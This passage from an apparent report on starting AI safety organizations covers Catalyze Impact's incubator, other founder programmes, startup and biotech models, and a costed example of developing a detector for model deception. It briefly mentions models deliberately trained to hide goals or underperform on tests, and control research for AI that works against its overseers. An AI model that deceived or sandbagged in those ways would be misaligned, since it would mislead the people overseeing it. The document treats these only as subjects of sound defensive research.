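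A founder can also stay close to the research and let others manage most of the staff. Shlegeris at Redwood is one of Kidd's examples of a founder in a research-heavy role. This arrangement uses the founder's rarest skill, and the growing organizations in the MATS interviews had it in mind when they looked for managers without strong views of their own. The founder still has to make the decisions that only the person in charge can make, such as dismissing someone or turning down a funder's conditions.

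Finally, some founders learn to manage on the job. Kidd did so at MATS, which has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He took part in its five-person pilot and then helped run the next programme, so he could make his early mistakes on a small scale. He credits MATS's survival partly to conventional practices that some similar projects avoided, such as having a human resources department. However, MATS is a training programme rather than a research organization. Kidd also told Haimes that it was one of the few projects from the 2022 funding boom to survive, so others may have learned on the job and still closed.

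A researcher can probably learn enough operations on the job to get started more easily than an operator can acquire research taste. Kidd thinks people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run team, while technical skills usually take long, direct experience with AI models or a technical degree.

### Evidence from founders in other fields

No study compares these arrangements in AI safety, but researchers have studied the founders of ordinary companies. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020) examined 2.7 million people in the United States who had founded companies with at least one employee. Their average age was 42, while founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies averaged 45. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to reach that fastest-growing group, and founders who had already worked in the same industry also did much better.

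This result probably applies partly to AI safety organizations. Experience helps with managing and hiring in any organization, which is consistent with Ajeya Cotra's remark that seed grants led to complications, particularly with younger founders. But the study measured growth, which is a poor measure of research quality. Experience in the same industry is also scarce in a field where half the staff are new. A 45-year-old from another industry would bring management skills but would still need a co-founder who knows the research.

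The evidence on co-founders is more mixed. *Sole Survivors* (Greenberg and Mollick, 2018) compared solo founders with teams, using about 3,500 ventures that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Companies with one founder lasted longer than those with several, and earned more than those founded by pairs and about as much as those with larger teams. This is a good reason to doubt that every founder needs a partner. However, people who start alone may be the ones who can already do everything themselves. Kickstarter ventures have also shown that customers want their product, and they may never need to manage senior researchers. Survival also means less for a research nonprofit, which could last for years on grants without producing anything useful.

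Co-founders often fall out. In *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), Noam Wasserman drew on data from nearly 10,000 founders of American technology and life-science startups. Each additional friendship or family tie within a founding team raised the rate of founder departures by almost 30%, while teams of former colleagues were more stable. He also cites an older survey in which venture capitalists blamed 65% of failures on problems within the management team, although investors have a reason to blame managers rather than their own choice of company.

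Nonprofits have no shares, so their founders avoid one of the most common disputes, over how to divide ownership. They can still fall out over who is in charge, what to research and whether to take a particular funder's money. Founders in AI safety are especially tempted to choose friends as cofounders because the field is small and people often live, work and socialize in the same few cities. Wasserman's results suggest that a researcher looking for an operator should start with former colleagues and be wary of choosing a friend they have never worked with.

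## Incubators and founder programmes

Few people have all the abilities a founder needs, and many would-be founders also lack a co-founder, an office or any contact with donors. Incubators and accelerators try to fill these gaps, and about ten now work on AI safety. Catalyze Impact's programme is the most useful to examine closely, because it takes people at a very early stage and has published its plans, its targets and some of its results.

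### How Catalyze Impact's programme works

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze in 2023. She had recently reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* describes the new programme as similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's.

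On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, Catalyze Impact proposed a three-month programme for up to 20 people, with two months in London. The budget was $635,000, nearly half of it for participants' housing and stipends. The stipend would be about $2,400 a month, which Catalyze considered low.

Catalyze soon had the same money problems as the organizations it wanted to help. In late 2023, it needed about $5,000 a month. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who had a regranting budget on Manifund, gave it $15,000 so that it could survive three months while larger donors decided whether to fund it. He saw nobody else preparing to start an incubator for safety organizations. But he worried that two of Catalyze's three team members had little experience of building organizations, and that the field might not have enough senior researchers to found many good organizations right away. He recommended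 a small trial first.

By about June 2024, Catalyze had raised about $130,000, half the minimum it had set for even a reduced version of its plan. The pilot finally started in November 2024, with the time in London cut to about a month.

**Selection.** Catalyze Impact looked for people with technical experience, people who could handle operations or had founded something before, and people with a mixture of both. Applicants needed a preliminary plan for an organization or a willingness to join someone who had one. Catalyze said in its proposal that it would show the most promising plans to a panel of experts with differing opinions. The criteria were a clear path to impact, room to grow, and how promising the panel found the idea. Catalyze also wanted to screen applicants' motives, partly to avoid incubating an organization that ended up speeding up AI development.

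In the first phase, held online in November and December, participants tried out possible co-founders in short joint projects, which also developed their plans. At the end, they decided whether to commit to a partner, and Catalyze decided whether the pair should continue. Ending a partnership is easy at this point because nobody has signed a contract, hired staff or accepted a grant.

Researchers are more likely to find a suitable partner in a larger group. If a researcher meets ten possible partners and each has a 10% chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With eight, it falls to 57%. The real chance of pairing up is lower in both cases because two researchers may want the same partner. Catalyze gave a similar reason for not wanting to cut its cohort from 20 people to 16.

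**Time together in London.** In January, the pairs that continued moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several safety organizations. They began building their organizations there and prepared to raise money. Catalyze gave them access to mentors and advisers, and a stipend if they asked for one. Francesca Gomez, a co-founder of Wiser Human, later said that the mentors' candid weekly feedback sharpened her team's thinking.

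**Pitches to donors.** Catalyze also organizes a group of donors called the seed funding circle. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, members consider three to six nonprofit proposals in each round, most of them from the incubator. Members can decide what to fund or leave the decision to independent regrantors who know the field. Founders can therefore get an answer without first persuading a large institution, but each round has room for only about half of a cohort as large as the incubator's first.

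### What happened to the first cohort

Catalyze Impact reported in 2025 that the pilot attracted over 200 applicants and incubated eleven organizations. Their projects varied widely. Luthien wanted to build tools that let companies apply research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their overseers. Anchor Research was testing whether AI agents drift from their goals when they run for days or weeks. TamperSec was building a box that holds AI hardware and erases a secret key if somebody tampers with it. Netholabs was recording the brains of mice to model them.

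More Light protects insiders who speak out against AI companies, and AI Leadership Collective planned fellowships for employees of those companies. Neither does technical research, although Catalyze had advertised the programme as being for technical research organizations. Eight of the eleven organizations were nonprofits or expected to become one, and three were companies.

Co-founder matching was central to the programme, yet seven of the eleven organizations listed only one founder when Catalyze Impact introduced them in early 2025. This suggests that matching is difficult even when a programme is designed around it. The trials didn't necessarily fail, since a trial is also useful if it shows two people that they shouldn't start an organization together.

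The table compares Catalyze's original targets with what it and its founders had reported by about mid-2025.

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | The largest sum reported was about $190,000 |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder they still work with four months after the programme | Nine of the 16 listed founders (56%) were in teams at the end |
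| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | Not due until early 2027 |
| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | 85% said the London phase was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done |

The co-founder figure may be generous, because some teams may have existed before the programme and some participants may have left without an organization. It is also slightly out of date, because Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, who were listed with separate projects, soon founded Coordinal Research together. Counting them as a team raises the share to 11 of 16, or 69%, but Mehta's organization later lost co-founders.

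The funding target looks unrealistic in hindsight. Four of the eleven organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million each, but only TamperSec said it sought that much. Most of the others wanted between $100,000 and $700,000, so they would have missed the target even if donors had given them everything they asked for.

Most of the money Catalyze reported went to two organizations. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 of the $500,000 it wanted, and Coordinal had raised $110,000. Wiser Human had received $15,000 of the $400,000 it wanted. Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective said her project had also found seed funding but gave no amount. By then she described it as a communications project, so it had apparently changed direction within a few months.

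These figures come from the closing report on Catalyze's Manifund grant, written a few months after the programme, so they don't show what each organization raised in its first year. At least one of the organizations, Mehta's Coordinal, was winding down by May 2026. Catalyze's proposal had given a medium to high chance that a significant portion of its organizations would have little impact.

Judging the pilot fairly would require knowing how many staff the other organizations employ today, what they have published, and whether donors outside Catalyze's network have funded a second year. Second-year funding is probably the most informative, because donors deciding on it can assess a year of work instead of a pitch.

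### Other programmes

Catalyze expects participants to bring an idea or join someone who has one. The Future of Life Foundation instead starts from its own ideas for new organizations and then looks for people to lead them. This lets it choose gaps that no applicant has noticed, but it needs to find leaders who believe in somebody else's idea.

Halcyon Futures seeks out established leaders and supports them with grants and investments. They may already know how to manage staff and raise money, so they need less training than Catalyze's participants. But there are few such leaders, and most have good jobs. Kidd's worry about a shortage of senior people applies to Halcyon at least as much as to Catalyze.

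Some programmes mainly serve people who want to start companies. *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory, lists 5050, a programme of 12 to 14 weeks run by the investment firm Fifty Years, and def/acc, a defensive technology programme at Entrepreneur First, which invests in people before they have a company. "Defensive technology" covers much more than AI safety. A startup that makes software for medical diagnosis might qualify, so the commercial success of def/acc's graduates is weak evidence of the programme's effect on risk from AI. Seldon Lab is an accelerator for startups working on AI safety and security.

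BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has an incubation week. A week is long enough to improve a pitch and find out whether someone enjoys this kind of work, but too short to test a partnership.

Three programmes are tied to existing institutions. MATS has a founding stream for general managers. The Constellation Institute in Berkeley has an incubator, and its job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator* lists incubation, employment, advisory roles and contract work as ways into the field. Talos Network is testing an incubation track within its fellowship for people who want to found AI policy organizations in Europe, and plans to give them funding as well as advice.

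Surplus is the newest of these incubators. Manifund and Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, started it in July 2026.

The table below compares the programmes whose approach is clearest. It includes Charity Entrepreneurship because Catalyze copied much of its design.

| Programme | Who takes part | What it supplies | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact (pilot) | People with a plan, or willing to join someone who has one | Co-founder trials, mentors, stipend on request, introductions to donors | About three months | 11 organizations |
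| Future of Life Foundation | Leaders for ideas it has already chosen | The idea and help with starting | Varies | New organizations |
| Halcyon Futures | Established leaders it seeks out | Grants and investments | Varies | New nonprofits and companies |
| 5050 | Scientists and engineers | Training as founders | 12–14 weeks | Mostly companies |
| MATS founding stream | Would-be general managers | Training and contact with researchers | One MATS programme | None yet |
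| Charity Entrepreneurship (2027 animal round) | People without a settled idea | Co-founder, problem to work on, training, stipend, seed grant | Eight weeks, then three months of exploration | Over 50 charities across all rounds, none from an AI round |

The terms depend largely on who runs the programme. An investment firm usually wants shares in return for its money, so it needs ideas that can earn revenue. A charity can support work that will never have customers, but its participants have to keep raising money from donors. Someone who wants to publish research that AI companies can use for free is usually better off in a charity's programme.

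These programmes can also change or close quickly. The MATS stream and Surplus both began in 2026. Catalyze announced in 2025 that it would run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. A directory listing doesn't show that a programme is still accepting applicants, so would-be founders should check for a current application deadline before making plans.

### Why Charity Entrepreneurship stayed out of AI

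Charity Entrepreneurship, whose parent organization is now called Ambitious Impact, had far more experience incubating nonprofits than anyone in AI safety. Donors repeatedly offered to fund an AI programme, but Charity Entrepreneurship declined and said it did not expect to work on AI however much money was available.

Its main reason was that none of its staff considered AI the most important cause. Many were also sceptical about how much anyone can know in this area. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025), Savoie explained a similar view of his own. He distrusts models of expected value, which multiply how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. In his experience, dramatic estimates based on little evidence tend to shrink towards zero as more evidence comes in. The case for AI safety often depends on such estimates, since it involves a catastrophe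 that has never happened and research whose effect on the risk is hard to measure.

This is a reasonable rule for choosing among health charities, because a trial can show within a few years whether one works. It is less convincing for AI, where decisive evidence might arrive too late to be useful. Still, the rule explains why more money would not have changed the organization's decision.

Charity Entrepreneurship also pointed out that several groups had already tried to incubate projects in this area without producing much. One was the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which lasted about a year and published an account of what went wrong. This raised the question of why earlier incubators had not achieved more if, as many people claimed, money and unused talent were both available. Catalyze's pilot only partly answers that question, because it shows that a small team can get eleven projects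 started but doesn't show that many of them can last.

Nothing suggests that Ambitious Impact has changed its position, although it announced a new chief executive in December 2025. Its 2026 rounds covered animal welfare, global health, climate and philanthropy. Its next round, which starts in February 2027, is only for animal charities. None of the announcements it published up to August 2026 mentions an AI round in its title.

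Ambitious Impact's methods might not work as well in AI safety. In most past rounds, its researchers chose an idea after studying the evidence, and the founders carried it out. Savoie therefore prefers an entrepreneur with no research skills to a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills, and says academics have struggled in the programme. An AI safety research organization usually has to develop its own ideas for years and can't leave the research to the incubator, so Catalyze was right to look for technical people as well as entrepreneurs.

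### Whether programmes cause their graduates' success

Catalyze's participants estimated that the programme had brought their work forward by about 11 months on average. Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without it. Jai Dhyani, who founded Luthien, said he had no idea how to build an organization when he started, but had over a year of runway within three months of finishing.

These accounts are some evidence that the programme helped, especially where founders describe something specific they lacked before. But people are bad at estimating what they would have done otherwise, and founders who have just received money through an incubator have good reason to praise it. Mehta's experience also shows that a programme can be essential to founding an organization even if the organization doesn't last.

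At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants said their time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This rose to 85% at the end of the London phase. The second phase may have been better, but the rise may also reflect selection. Catalyze selected people between the two surveys, and those who had failed to find a good partner were less likely to be in London to answer.

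The same problem affects any comparison between participants and other founders. Suppose 200 people apply to an incubator, and 20 of them would start a funded organization within a year without any help. The incubator admits 20 applicants and chooses well, so 8 of those it admits come from this group. After the programme, 10 of the 20 participants have a funded organization, compared with 12 of the 180 rejected applicants, but the programme led to only two additional organizations.

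| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 180 |
| Would have succeeded without the programme | 8 (40%) | 12 (7%) |
| Did succeed | 10 (50%) | 12 (7%) |

In a hypothetical example, a programme raises its participants' success rate by 10 percentage points but appears to raise it by 43, because it selects people who were already more likely to succeed. This bias grows as an incubator gets better at choosing people, so the best programmes are especially hard to judge from their graduates' success.

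Savoie says about a third of Ambitious Impact's charities become leaders in their field, compared with perhaps one in ten of those started by other founders in the same movement. He credits part of the difference to stronger co-founders and better ideas. He also says some funders and talented job applicants are more enthusiastic about an Ambitious Impact charity than about an identical one that did not go through the programme. This reputation helps each charity, but it may only move money and staff away from others that are just as good.

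Fundraising is therefore a weak measure of an incubator's success, especially for Catalyze, which introduces founders to donors and then reports the donations as results. Money from the seed funding circle shows that Catalyze can find donors and that they liked the pitch, but not that the research is good. The figure is still worth reporting because a new organization can't do much without money, but it should not be the main measure.

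Several programmes can also take credit for the same organization, so a donor who adds up the organizations each programme claims will count some of them two or three times. TamperSec named four bodies that had supported it, including Catalyze and Entrepreneur First's def/acc. Dhyani, Mehta and Thibodeau had all been through MATS. When Kidd made his grant to Catalyze, he disclosed that funders might judge MATS partly by what its alumni achieve, and that he expected many of Catalyze's participants to be MATS alumni. He was also an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and a co-founder of the office where it planned to meet.

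A better test would compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. The incubator could also draw lots among applicants it finds equally good, as researchers sometimes do when they study business training. It would then follow both groups for two or three years. However, the groups would be small. If 10 of 20 admitted people and 6 of 20 rejected people were running organizations after two years, the gap could easily be due to chance. Several programmes would have to pool their results over multiple cohorts.

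Until then, the most useful evidence is about particular steps. A programme can record how many people met a co-founder there and still work with them a year later. It can also ask donors whether they would have heard of an organization without the introduction. This evidence doesn't measure the effect on AI risk, but collecting it requires much less guesswork than estimating how many months the programme saved.

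### Ideas that are hard to pitch

An incubator that ends with a pitch may favour ideas that are easy to explain. Donors who hear several proposals in one round can quickly understand a tool that checks whether an AI agent misbehaves, but they may struggle with an agenda that depends on unfamiliar mathematics, even if fewer people are working on it. Catalyze's criteria could add to this bias, since researchers with a new theory often can't show a clear path to impact or explain how their work would grow.

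Catalyze wanted a panel whose members disagreed with one another, and one of its board members was Stan van Wingerden of Timaeus, whose agenda rests on difficult mathematics. Catalyze's pilot included unusual projects. Live Theory wanted AI systems to adapt research ideas to each new situation, because it thought no single fixed definition could capture concepts such as deception. Aintelope was studying whether simulated versions of fear, loyalty and maternal bonding could make AI agents safer.

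After admission, however, these projects still had to raise money. Catalyze reported funding amounts for three organizations, all of which had ideas that are fairly easy to explain. Luthien and Wiser Human built on existing research into AI control, and Coordinal wanted to automate work on existing agendas. This fits the objection, but three cases are too few to show a bias, and Catalyze presented them only as examples. Wiser Human also received very little, so a familiar idea was not enough to secure substantial funding.

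Incubators could reduce the problem by choosing neglected areas before they recruit. The Future of Life Foundation can do this because it starts from its own ideas. Ambitious Impact is trying another version in its 2027 animal round. Founders will choose from problems its researchers consider neglected, then have three paid months to find a solution before they pitch. This approach costs more than going straight to donors and relies on the incubator's researchers to recognize a good problem. That may be the hardest part in AI safety, where experts disagree about which problems matter most.

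A founder with an unusual research agenda may do better pitching first to a single regrantor who understands the subject than to a room of donors. The founder then has to convince only one person, and can spend hours explaining the agenda instead of minutes.

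## What startup and biotech practice offers as a model

Safety incubators are too new to show which way of starting organizations works best, but most borrow from older programmes for companies. An accelerator such as Y Combinator invests in teams that already exist. A talent investor such as Entrepreneurs First picks individuals before they have a team or an idea. Biotech firms such as Flagship Pioneering and Third Rock Ventures develop ideas themselves and recruit leaders for the few that survive.

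### Y Combinator: investing in existing teams

Paul Graham and three partners started Y Combinator in 2005, after students at a Harvard talk asked him how to build a startup. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) describes how the partners took on eight teams over one summer and gave them about as much money as graduate students received in summer stipends. Experienced founders and investors spoke to the teams. The summer ended with a "Demo Day", when the teams gave short presentations to investors. Later accelerators copied most of this.

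Y Combinator originally paid about $20,000 for 6% of a company, according to Ralston's *A New Standard Deal* (2020). It now invests $500,000 in every company it accepts. As Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal*, $125,000 of this buys 7% of the company. The other $375,000 turns into shares later, on the best terms the company has given any other early investor. If those terms value the company at $15 million, Y Combinator gets another 2.5%. The company doesn't have to reach any milestones to receive the money.

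Standard terms make it possible to back many teams after only a brief check. The leading accelerators that Hallen and colleagues studied interviewed applicants for 10 to 30 minutes at a time. Most of these companies can fail as long as a few do extremely well. If a company sells for $1 billion, a 7% stake brings in $70 million, enough for 140 more investments of $500,000. (This ignores the shares that later investors receive, which would shrink the stake.)

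### Entrepreneurs First: choosing people before ideas

Entrepreneurs First, formerly Entrepreneur First, begins with a 12-week stage in London called FORM. Participants receive £6,000 for living or company costs, look for a co-founder and test ideas. Those who never form a company owe nothing. An investment committee then decides which teams to back with up to $250,000. Entrepreneurs First invests $125,000 of that in return for 8% of the company. The funded teams move to San Francisco for LAUNCH, a second 12-week stage that ends with pitches to investors.

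Entrepreneur First can't judge a business that doesn't exist yet, so it looks for an "edge", meaning knowledge of a technology or an industry that could plausibly support a company six months later. Most participants start a company with a stranger. Matt Clifford, one of the firm's founders, says in McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing* that people in Silicon Valley used to warn against this.

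Lewin (2022) reported in *Stripe founders back Entrepreneur First in latest $158m round of funding* that 80% of Entrepreneur First participants found a co-founder. Of the 626 companies the programme had created by then, 450 (72%) were still operating, though many were only a year or two old. Finding a co-founder is much easier than starting a company. Undated slides from Entrepreneur First list over 1,500 alumni and over 250 companies. If each company had two founders, only about a third of the alumni had started one.

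### Flagship and Third Rock: ideas before leaders

Third Rock's three founders toured academic laboratories in the 2000s and saw impressive discoveries that rarely went beyond journal publication. Most investors wanted later-stage companies, according to Fortune's *Third Rock Ventures giving birth to a new generation of biotechs* (2015), so the three set up a firm to conceive and build companies itself.

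Flagship, which launched the vaccine maker Moderna, does this in four stages. Flagship Pioneering's *Process* describes them as follows:

- **Explorations.** Staff scientists ask "what if" questions and work with outside experts to find the weaknesses in each idea. Flagship conducts 80 to 100 explorations a year.
- **ProtoCos.** Promising ideas become prototype companies with a number instead of a name. Flagship closes those that fail in the laboratory.
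- **NewCos.** The survivors get a name, substantial money, a board and a chief executive.
- **GrowthCos.** The company becomes independent and raises money from outside investors.

Each startup receives roughly $1.5 million at the prototype stage, all of it from Flagship, according to Fortune (2023). Later sums are far larger. Lila Sciences' *The future of discovery* (2025) announced $200 million in seed money from Flagship and others for Lila, an AI company that had begun in Flagship's laboratories two years earlier.

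Flagship's own figures differ on how many prototypes survive. Its website gives 8 to 10 new prototypes and 6 to 8 named companies a year, which implies that about three-quarters survive. Its founder, Noubar Afeyan, gave lower odds in an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’*. He said that Flagship makes about 15 prototypes a year and that six or seven of them become companies a year or two later. On either account, Flagship drops more than 80% of its ideas at the cheapest stage, before they become prototypes, and only 7 or 8% become named companies.

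Afeyan says identifying companies by number makes it easier to close one that fails Flagship's "killer questions". Moderna was originally LS18, the firm's eighteenth life sciences company. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, was a senior partner at Flagship before he took the job.

Third Rock Ventures calls its stages Discover, Launch, Build and Transform, according to Wikipedia's *Third Rock Ventures*. Its co-founder Bob Tepper said in Xconomy's *Q&A With Bob Tepper on What’s Next for Third Rock Ventures* (2013) that early ideas take relatively little effort, while a company close to launch can occupy four or five people full-time. The firm also lends its own staff to new companies as interim managers, who hand over to a permanent team in the Build stage.

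### Whether these programmes help

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator that gave each participating startup about $40,000 and six months of shared office space without taking any shares. Judges ranked the applicants, and the programme normally took about the top 100 in each round. The study used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares startups just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally good, so a later gap between them is probably due to the programme.

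Two months into the programme, startups could also compete for a place in a school. Those admitted had monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, who held them to the goals they had set. They also got introductions and publicity. The cutoff for admission was a pitch score of 3.6 out of 5. About 8% of startups in the score band just below it got in, compared with 54% in the band just above.

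The school, combined with the money and office space, raised a startup's probability of securing more funding by 21%. Average funds raised tripled from $37,000 to $112,000, and average staff doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that money and office space helped on their own, but they could have missed a modest effect. The programme did not follow its ranking strictly, so ranking above the cutoff raised a startup's chance of taking part by only 16 to 32 percentage points. The school results rest on just 59 admitted startups, and some of the benefit may have come from the publicity. Leatherbee was also on the programme's advisory board.

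Hallen and colleagues instead used confidential lists from three leading American accelerators to compare 45 accepted startups with 217 that had reached the next-to-last round. The table shows how much better or worse the accepted startups did in each of four cohorts from 2011 and 2012, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

| Outcome | B, 2012 | E, 2012 | X, 2012 | E, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
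| Still operating or acquired (percentage points) | +26.1 | +31.5 | +34.5 | +20.8 |
| At least 11 staff, if still independent (percentage points) | +75.4 | +30.5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Money raised | +171% | +47% | +47% | No clear effect |
| Web traffic after a year | +917% | +705% | +88% | −33% |

Accelerator E went from poor results to good ones in a year, so a programme's name is a weak guide to how much the next cohort will benefit. The adjustment may also have missed some differences. For example, founders who had raised venture capital before were far more likely to get a place.

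Hallen and colleagues favour learning, rather than the accelerator's name impressing investors, as the explanation for why startups do better. If the name were the main reason, it should matter least to founders who already have a record, but the effect on funds raised was larger for teams with an experienced founder. Their 70 or so interviews pointed to intensive advice from many different outsiders as the source of the learning. This fits the Chilean result and suggests that a safety programme should put at least as much effort into finding good advisers as into providing office space.

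*How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* reports almost the opposite on survival. In that study, accelerator companies closed earlier and more often than others, and those that closed had raised less money. The two studies covered different programmes, which may explain the disagreement. Closing early can also be a good outcome, because it frees the founders and the remaining money for something better.

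None of this research measures whether a programme improves scientific work. The evidence for venture creation is even weaker. Citeline's *Third Rock Ventures Rolls Its Own* concluded that it was hard to say definitively whether Third Rock's strategy was working, although investors had just given the firm another half a billion dollars.

### AIM's two philanthropic versions

Ambitious Impact (AIM) has tried to adapt both venture creation and the startup programme to philanthropy. Its Charity Entrepreneurship programme resembles Flagship in that researchers usually choose the ideas before founders arrive. For the February 2026 round, they recommended six new ideas, including training for workers at brick kilns in South Asia. AIM can often rely on existing experiments to test its ideas, whereas Flagship has to run its own. Earlier research had found, for example, that training kiln workers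 could cut emissions by around 20%.

Charity Entrepreneurship reports that it has started over 50 charities since 2018, which have raised more than $68 million. It offers founders up to $200,000 in seed funding and has paid out $3.6 million in total, an average of at most $72,000 per charity. All these figures are self-reported, and its estimates of impact need particular caution because the same announcement gives the number of people its charities have reached as more than 75 million in one place and more than 35 million in another.

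AIM's other programme, Founding to Give, started companies. Its founders pledged to give effective charities half of what they would earn from selling their companies. Over two rounds, the programme drew more than 3,000 applications, selected 38 founders and launched 24 startups. Several founders later won places at leading accelerators, including Y Combinator.

AIM ended the programme anyway. It had found several promising versions, but each needed its own design, and the best ones needed different talent and contacts from those AIM had built for nonprofits. An incubator for companies that do good directly would work best if it stuck to one sector, where co-founders are easier to match and advisers know the customers. A programme meant to generate large donations should probably launch hundreds of companies a year from somewhere like San Francisco. Businesses that could only cover their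 costs would need donations to start, so AIM decided to judge them by the same standard as its charities.

AIM also concluded that companies which attract ordinary investors and do a lot of direct good exist mostly in biotech, health, emerging markets, climate and talent. AI safety is not on this list, but that is only mild evidence against safety companies, since AIM does not work on AI and may not have looked hard for them. The organizers of the Surplus incubator were more hopeful, and planned to concentrate on software and give $100,000 in seed funding.

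### What safety research can borrow

Cheap early tests are the most useful practice to copy. Flagship spends $1.5 million per prototype to find out whether an idea works before it recruits a chief executive. Open Philanthropy granted Apollo Research almost exactly that amount for startup costs in 2023, which helped launch a whole organization. Many safety experiments need only a few researchers and some computing power, so they could cost much less than a biotech prototype.

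Safety organizations could also separate the roles of inventor and chief executive, as the Future of Life Foundation does. But even in biotech, great chief executives are often hard to find, especially since most candidates have never held the job, according to the investor's blog LifeSciVC. A safety organization also needs a leader who can tell when the research is going wrong, so the inventor should keep real authority over the research.

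Finally, founders and funders could expect to stop most attempts. An idea identified by a number, with a three-month budget, is easier to abandon than an organization with a name, a website and staff who have left other jobs. This works best if the researchers have another project to join afterwards. Flagship's scientists can move to the next exploration, while the founder of a failed nonprofit usually has to look for work.

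### A safety agenda in the biotech stages

Suppose a research group wants to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is deceiving its users.

**Exploration.** One researcher spends a month on the question "What if deception leaves a similar trace inside a model, whatever the lie is about?" Critics suggest the quickest way to disprove the idea. If nobody can think of a result that would count against the idea, the group drops it.

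For the prototype, two researchers spend three months on a decisive experiment. A separate team trains a dozen models to deceive in different ways, such as hiding a goal or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers build their deception detector using six of these models, then run it unchanged on the other six. To pass, it must catch at least 80% of the deceptive answers and do clearly better than a second AI model that only reads the answers.

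The detector must also raise very few false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the detector would catch 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At 0.01%, it would flag about 100 honest answers, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. The researchers should therefore set the limit near 0.01% before they see any results.

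**New organization.** If the detector passes, the group appoints a chief executive and raises about $1.5 million to test it on the most advanced models the group can access. Outside funders and AI companies get involved once the detector works on those models.

The table shows what this might cost for 20 ideas, based on Apollo's estimate of what a researcher costs.

| Stage | Ideas | Cost of each | Total |
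|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Prototype | 4 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| New organization | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The total is $2.2 million. Giving the four best ideas $1.5 million each without the experiment would cost $6 million.

In this example, the group would learn more from a failure than from a success. A detector that can't find deception that researchers planted is unlikely to find subtler kinds, but one that passes may still miss deception that a more capable model develops by itself during training.

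Some good agendas would also fail a three-month test. Timaeus had to develop ways to estimate its theory's central quantity before it could check the theory even in small networks. A group that insisted on quick experiments would probably have rejected this work.

Even a successful idea may not need a new organization. Flagship Labs' *A great algorithm needs an ecosystem* argues that an algorithmic advance is often worth more when several existing companies can use it than when it has to justify a company of its own. Flagship staff wrote the piece to promote a unit that works this way, but the point also applies to the detector, which an established safety organization might get into use sooner than a new one could.

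### Whether the comparison misleads

People who want safety founders to copy startups can point to speed and scale. Entrepreneurs First's chief executive says in Lewin's *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (2026) that its companies often raise $2–3 million within three or four days at the end of the programme. Investors' money also leaves more of donors' limited funds for work that will never make a profit. In 2024, Clifford ran the def/acc programme to help people start companies that would improve the outcome of advanced AI. He believes such programmes produce founders who would not otherwise have become founders, which is also what Kidd wants for AI safety.

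Sceptics reply that safety research lacks the feedback that startups get from customers. Clifford himself says most early failures happen because customers won't pay for the product. A safety organization can have paying customers without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, or do excellent work that no company wants to buy because it shows the company's own model is dangerous.

The financial rewards are different too. Clifford notes that in venture capital the winners earn enough to pay for all the other investments many times over. A safety nonprofit that makes an important discovery and publishes it for free returns no money to its donors, who have to find new money for the next attempt. Its staff also have no valuable shares to make up for low pay.

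Startups don't always get quick feedback, however. Entrepreneurs First's portfolio was worth over $16 billion on paper in March 2026, but after more than a decade the firm had not yet sold any of its holdings. Biotech companies can also go years without a product to sell, and their investors judge them by experiments in the meantime. So AI safety organizations may still be able to adopt some startup and biotech practices, even without revenue.

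Safety researchers can copy the early stages of venture creation, where the aim is to discard bad ideas before spending much money on them. In biotech, experiments lead up to a drug trial, which can measure whether patients live longer. Safety researchers have no agreed equivalent for finding out which of the remaining ideas work, because they are trying to prevent harm from systems that mostly don't exist yet.

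The startup model suits a team whose customers can check what they are buying, such as hardware that resists tampering or software that monitors AI agents. Experimental research is closer to the biotech model, and a long theoretical agenda fits neither well.

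## Legal form and fiscal sponsorship

A founder may have a good research agenda and a willing donor but no legal way to take the money. If the donor pays the founder personally, the tax authority may tax the grant as income. Some grantmakers insist on paying a public charity. These are mostly private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts holding money that people have already set aside for charity). Donor-advised funds matter to safety organizations. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $1.1 million from them in its *Funders*.

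The group also needs an employer to run its payroll and sponsor work visas. A legal entity should sign the contract for computing power, because a founder who signs it personally is liable for the bill.

### Registering a charity

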